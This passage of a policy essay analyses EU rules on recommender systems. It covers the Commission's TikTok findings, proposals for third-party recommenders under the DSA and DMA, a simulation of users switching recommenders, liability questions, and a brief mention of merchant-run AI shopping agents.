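The investigators also examined TikTok's user controls and found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. If they are right, this supports Busch's distrust of options that the platform itself designs. But outsiders cannot check the result, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them.

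TikTok's main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which are supposed to break up series of similar videos without any action by the user. The Commission considers them ineffective, and Isola shows why TikTok's own evidence does not settle whether they work. The company does not disclose how much repetition it tolerates. It also supports its estimate of the remaining risk with figures on the removal of videos that break its rules, although dispersion deals with videos that don't.

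The Commission's remedy still leaves room for choice. According to Martin, it wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as how long they watch. Users would then influence the ordinary feed without having to find a switch. This differs from the option without profiling in Article 38, because a system that uses someone's stated preferences to predict her interests may still be profiling her. A feed without profiling, meanwhile, could ignore what users ask for and show everyone the same popular videos.

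A default that protects everyone suits people who are young, unwell or unable to stop scrolling better than a switch does, because they are the least likely to look for a setting and keep using it. But a default also depends on what the platform does. According to a Bloomberg report that Martin cites, TikTok introduced design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users.

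EU lawmakers are pursuing both approaches. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would forbid platforms to rely solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Shortly before the Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act, Isola expected it to give consumers accessible controls for turning off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll.

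This second route is largely untried in online retail, Busch's main subject. The General Court accepted in the Amazon case that very large marketplaces can pose systemic risks, including to consumer protection, so the Commission could examine whether a shop's ordinary ranking harms its customers. The Commission's findings on addictive design and rabbit holes all concern social media, where the harm is to mental health. A shop that ranks its most profitable kettle first does smaller, less visible harm, and investigators would need different evidence to prove it.

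## Choice among recommender systems from third parties

A platform still does the ranking itself when it adds a feed without profiling or changes its ordinary feed to satisfy the Commission. Busch's more radical idea is to let users choose another company to do the ranking.

The idea comes from a 2020 white paper by scholars led by Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford. They saw the power of the dominant platforms as a threat to democracy and proposed "middleware", software from an outside company that filters or ranks a platform's content for the user. Busch's "RecommenderTech" would be a market for such software, including in online retail.

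In an online shop, a third-party recommender would work roughly like this:

1. The shop keeps its catalogue and goes on taking orders.
2. It opens an application programming interface (API), a channel through which other companies' software can request data such as prices, reviews and energy ratings.
3. The customer picks an outside recommender and decides whether it may see her purchase history.
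4. When she searches, the recommender scores the products with its own formula and returns an ordered list.
5. The shop shows her that list, and she buys from the shop as before.

The social network Bluesky already has something similar. Anyone can run a "custom feed" there. When a user opens one, the feed's operator sends back an ordered list of references to posts, and the Bluesky app fills in the text and pictures.

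How much influence the platform keeps depends on what it hands over in the second step. A large shop has millions of products, and it might send the outside recommender only a hundred candidates for each search. If it chose those with its own formula, a good product that the formula scored badly would never reach the recommender, and the platform would keep most of its influence.

### Amendment 1703

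In July 2021, the European Parliament's committee on the internal market and consumer protection was considering Amendment 1703 to the DSA, which would have required very large platforms to offer users "the choice of using recommender systems from third party providers, where available". Platforms would also have had to give those providers access to the same operating system, hardware or software features that their own recommenders use.

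Lawmakers left the amendment out of the final Act. Even if adopted, it would have left much unresolved. It gave providers access to "features" but did not mention the products, posts or personal data that a recommender needs. It also did not specify who would pay or who would be responsible for a harmful recommendation.

### The comparison with open banking

Busch's model for such a market is open banking. EU payments law requires banks to give authorised outside firms access to a customer's online payment account if the customer agrees. Some of these firms read account data, for example to show balances from several banks in one app, and others start payments on the customer's behalf. The bank still holds the account, but it no longer controls every service built on it. Busch thinks platforms could likewise keep hosting content while other companies compete to rank it.

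The comparison with banking is weakest for social media. A payment account mostly holds one customer's data, so her consent covers most of what an outside firm sees. A social media feed consists of other people's posts, some meant only for friends, and she cannot consent on their behalf. Online shops are closer to banks, because their catalogues are public and the customer's purchase history is her own. The analogy therefore suits online shops, Busch's main subject, better than the social media platforms Fukuyama's group had in mind.

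The quality of a recommendation is also harder to check than whether a payment has arrived, because a customer may never find out that a recommender overlooked the best kettle. A shop that earns more from some products than from others would lose income if it gave up control of the ranking, so it has a strong reason to make access difficult for outside recommenders.

Part of the open-banking model already exists. Article 6(9) of the European Union's DMA obliges gatekeepers to let users transfer their data, free of charge and in real time, to a company they authorise. According to the European Commission's first review of the DMA, *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), people can now transfer their Amazon purchase history, and more than 40 companies have built gatekeepers' data portability tools into their services. An outside recommender can therefore learn what a customer has bought,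 but Article 6(9) gives it no right to replace Amazon's list with its own. For that, Busch looks to Article 6(7).

### Whether Article 6(7) of the DMA covers recommenders

The Commission's draft of this article gave interoperability rights to providers of "ancillary services", such as payment and identification. Busch thought third-party recommenders could count as one. The final article drops the term and contains two separate duties, and Busch discusses only the second.

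The first duty concerns hardware and software features that a gatekeeper controls through its operating system or virtual assistant. It could help a recommender app that needs an iPhone function, but Amazon does not control its product ranking through a phone's operating system. The duty might more plausibly cover a voice assistant that suggests a single product, but the Commission has not designated any virtual assistant under the DMA.

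The second duty benefits companies that offer "services provided together with, or in support of, core platform services". Marketplaces and social networks are core platform services, so a recommender for Amazon or Instagram might qualify. Gatekeepers must open the features they use for such services "regardless of whether those features are part of the operating system". Busch's summary omits this phrase, although it best supports his reading.

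The drafting history suggests the opposite. According to the European Commission's *Non-paper from the Commission services on interoperability for messenger services*, an unofficial document from the negotiations, the main goal of the original provision was access to the gatekeeper's operating system and the features it controls.

It is also unclear whether a recommender supports the platform's service or is part of it. The DMA defines a social network as a platform on which people connect, share and discover content, and it lists "recommendations" among the means of doing so. This makes it hard to treat Instagram's recommender as a separate service. FOTI's *Opening Social Media* (2026), a paper from a think tank that campaigns to open up the large platforms, argues that the definition covers only profiles, content and the connections between them, and that recommendation is an extra. The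 explicit mention of recommendations counts against this reading. Busch has a better argument for treating recommenders as separate services on marketplaces, because the EU definition of an online intermediation service refers to helping traders and consumers start transactions and doesn't mention ranking.

The European Commission has so far applied Article 6(7) only to operating systems. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), which accompanies the DMA review, lists four: Apple's iOS and iPadOS, Google's Android and Microsoft's Windows. Apple received 102 requests for interoperability between May and December 2025. The new functions it has opened include one that lets other companies' apps work as an alarm clock. The document does not mention recommenders in its account of the article. It says the Commission is exploring whether Article 6(7) could address problems in cloud computing,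 so the Commission may later apply the article beyond operating systems.

As part of the review, the Commission also had to decide whether to extend to social networks a duty similar to Article 7 of the DMA, which requires WhatsApp and Facebook Messenger to exchange messages with rival services. Connecting rival networks is called horizontal interoperability. Third-party recommenders instead need vertical interoperability, which lets an outside service work on top of a platform.

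The Commission decided it was too early for an extension, citing the technical complexity, the limited demand for horizontal interoperability and the short experience with messaging. These reasons have little to do with third-party recommender systems. In a survey for the review, consumers in all 27 member states showed more interest in vertical than in horizontal interoperability, though companies and civil society groups were less clear about the purpose of either. The staff paper's examples of vertical services are content moderation and polling.

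WIK's *Study of interoperability tools in the digital single market* finds both kinds of interoperability technically feasible for social networks but warns that a badly designed duty to provide it could further entrench the gatekeepers. EFF, a digital rights group, finds it odd that the Commission cites complexity when the DMA already requires interoperability for messaging, which is also difficult.

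FOTI wants the Commission to extend Article 6(7) to social networks through a delegated act, which supplements a law without reopening it. The Commission would first have to conduct a market investigation. The same procedure could extend the article to marketplaces, though FOTI does not propose this. FOTI would benefit from a broad reading of the existing article, so its view that an extension is needed is evidence against Busch's reading. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, also says the DMA's interoperability rules do not cover social networks. As the law stands, Busch's reading is unlikely to succeed for social networks and is arguable but untested for shops.

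### A simulation of users who can switch

There is little evidence on whether people would be better off with a choice of recommenders. In *Fairness for niche users and providers*, McKinnie and Canel (2025) simulated a market with two recommenders, using real film ratings from 6,040 people. One recommender served everyone and the other specialised in horror, the favourite genre of about 89 users (1.47%).

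Each simulated user received a list of ten films a day for 100 days and picked one or none. The program scored each list by how well its films matched the user's taste in genres. It then updated the user's satisfaction score by taking an average that counted the previous satisfaction score twice and the new list's score once. For example, a user with a satisfaction score of 0.25 who received a list worth 0.05 would fall to (2 × 0.25 + 0.05) ÷ 3, or about 0.18. Users whose satisfaction was below 0.2 tried the other recommender, or returned to it if it had served them better. Everyone started with the general recommender and had to stay with it for the first 20 days.

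McKinnie and Canel also varied what happened to a user's profile, the record of her choices, when she switched. The table shows average satisfaction in the last ten days.

| What happens to the profile | Horror fans | Other users |
|---|---|---|
| No switching allowed | 0.246 | 0.413 |
| The old recommender keeps it; the new one starts afresh | 0.525 | 0.421 |
| The old recommender deletes it; the new one starts afresh | 0.508 | 0.423 |
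| It moves with the user | 0.501 | 0.417 |
| Both recommenders use all profiles | 0.511 | 0.422 |

Satisfaction among horror fans more than doubled under every rule, and other users' satisfaction did not fall. Film studios outside the horror genre lost few clicks under one rule and gained some under the other three. Horror fans did slightly worse when they could take their profiles along, possibly because profiles from the general recommender brought in information about other genres, which diluted the specialist's data on horror. But the differences between the four rules are small, and McKinnie and Canel say they would need repeated runs and statistical tests to confirm them.

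The large gain for horror fans comes partly from the simulation's design, which measures satisfaction by genre, so a recommender that specializes in horror will score well with them. The simulated users also pay nothing, know about both recommenders and notice when their lists get worse. Budzinski and Karg doubt that real people are this attentive. The simulation supports the claim that one recommender can serve a minority badly and that a specialized recommender can do better, but it doesn't measure how many people would look for one.

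FOTI reports that dozens of outside apps, recommendation systems and moderation tools have appeared on the open networks Bluesky and Mastodon. This shows that people will build such services when they have access. However, the count covers several kinds of tool and does not measure how many people use them. Bluesky also built its network for outside feeds from the start and makes posts public, so its experience is weak evidence of what would happen if a network like Facebook, where many posts are private, opened up.

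### Security and privacy

Busch accepts that connecting more systems creates more security risks. Each additional company that stores purchase histories could leak them, and a list of purchases can reveal an illness or a pregnancy.

Outside recommenders can avoid much of this risk by using less data. The outside supplier in the kettle example used no information about the customer. In the simulation, horror fans did just as well when the specialist received nothing from their old recommender. A recommender can also run on the user's own device. FOTI mentions Wayfinder, a browser extension not yet released in April 2026, which is meant to do this for YouTube. Such a program could rank friends' posts without sending them to another company, although the platform would have to supply the device with many more posts than the user sees.

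Article 6(7) lets gatekeepers take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of their systems. A similar rule for recommenders would be reasonable, but platforms could use it as an excuse to keep competitors out, so a regulator would have to examine their reasons.

### Who would pay, and who would build it?

For Busch, the crucial question is how third-party recommender systems would make money, and he cites the legal scholar Daphne Keller, who raised it in 2021. Such systems could charge a subscription or carry advertising. Busch asks how much consumers would pay for an unbiased ranking, and whether it would be right to leave people who can't afford one with the platform's own, possibly biased, ranking.

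Advertising or sales commissions would keep the service free but could bring the old bias back, as payments from booking sites did at Trivago. EU consumer law offers some protection by requiring traders to clearly disclose payments for a higher position in search results. An outside recommender for a shop would probably have to obey this rule too. But disclosure has the weaknesses that led Busch to look for alternatives.

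Some suppliers could operate without making a profit, which better answers the worry about fairness. Tournesol, for instance, recommends YouTube videos based on votes by its community. A consumer association could rank household goods using its own test results, perhaps with public money. Such services would not reach everyone, so the people who stay with the platform's ranking would still need the DSA's rules on systemic risks.

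It is also uncertain whether enough suppliers would appear. Busch cites Dipayan Ghosh and Ramesh Srinivasan, who questioned in 2021 whether middleware companies would be able and willing to counterbalance the dominant platforms. FOTI replies that lack of access holds them back. Tournesol, for example, cannot offer its service on every YouTube video.

Access alone may not be enough, judging by what has happened with messaging. Meta published its terms for connecting to WhatsApp in March 2024, but the first two services to use them, BirdyChat and Haiket, started only in November 2025. The European Commission considers it too soon to judge the results. Recommenders may be easier to start than messaging services, since a customer can use one even if none of her friends do. Specialist recommenders could also find enough customers on a very large platform. If 1.47% of 45 million users shared a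 taste, as horror fans did in the simulation, that would be about 660,000 people, though nobody knows how many of them would pay.

### Liability for what an outside recommender promotes

Suppose someone posts a false accusation and a recommender shows it to a hundred thousand people. Under Article 6 of the DSA, a platform that merely hosts the post is not liable as long as it does not know that the post is illegal and removes it once it finds out. The Court of Justice limited this protection in a 2026 ruling in joined cases C-188/24 and C-190/24, which concerned pornographic websites and an app that warns drivers about police checks.

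Hof (2026), who writes about open social networks and is not a lawyer, explains the reasoning in the commentary *The Algorithm, Singular*. An operator controls content if it sets up an algorithm that decides how and in what order the content spreads, "in the interest of the operator or that of its service". An operator with that control no longer counts as a mere host, even if it knows nothing about the individual post, and loses its protection against orders to monitor everything users upload. National courts still have to work out how broadly this applies, since moderation also influences what people see.

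The cases did not involve outside recommenders, but their reasoning could still matter for such systems. If a user chooses another company's ranking, the platform has a good argument that it does not control the order of the posts she sees. Large platforms might then have a reason to welcome outside recommenders, though they would remain responsible for the ranking they give everyone else.

The outside company could be in a worse position. It ranks the posts but does not store them, so it may not be able to claim a host's protection. National law would largely determine whether it has to pay damages. A small non-profit might decide the risk is too great. A provider could argue that the ruling concerns algorithms that serve the operator, whereas it ranks posts in the user's interest and by criteria she selected. This argument is weaker for a company that earns commissions, and no court has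 yet decided the point.

A third-party recommender could not show an illegal post once the platform had removed it, because the platform would still host all the posts. Harmful but legal material is harder to deal with. The duty to reduce systemic risks, which the Commission is using against TikTok's rabbit holes, applies only to very large platforms and search engines. A small third-party recommender could lead a teenager into the same kind of rabbit hole, and the duty would not apply to it. A law that opened platforms to third-party recommenders would therefore need to set some minimum duties for them and define who is liable for what.

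### AI shopping agents

Busch also discusses AI shopping agents in two other texts. In *The Digital Fairness Act and the Future of EU Consumer Law* (2026), a short CERRE comment from February, he calls them the "blind spot" of the consumer law debate. In a later paper, *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (2026), he warns that an agent run by a merchant may steer customers towards the merchant's own products. Neither the comment nor CERRE's summary of the later paper connects such agents with third-party recommenders.
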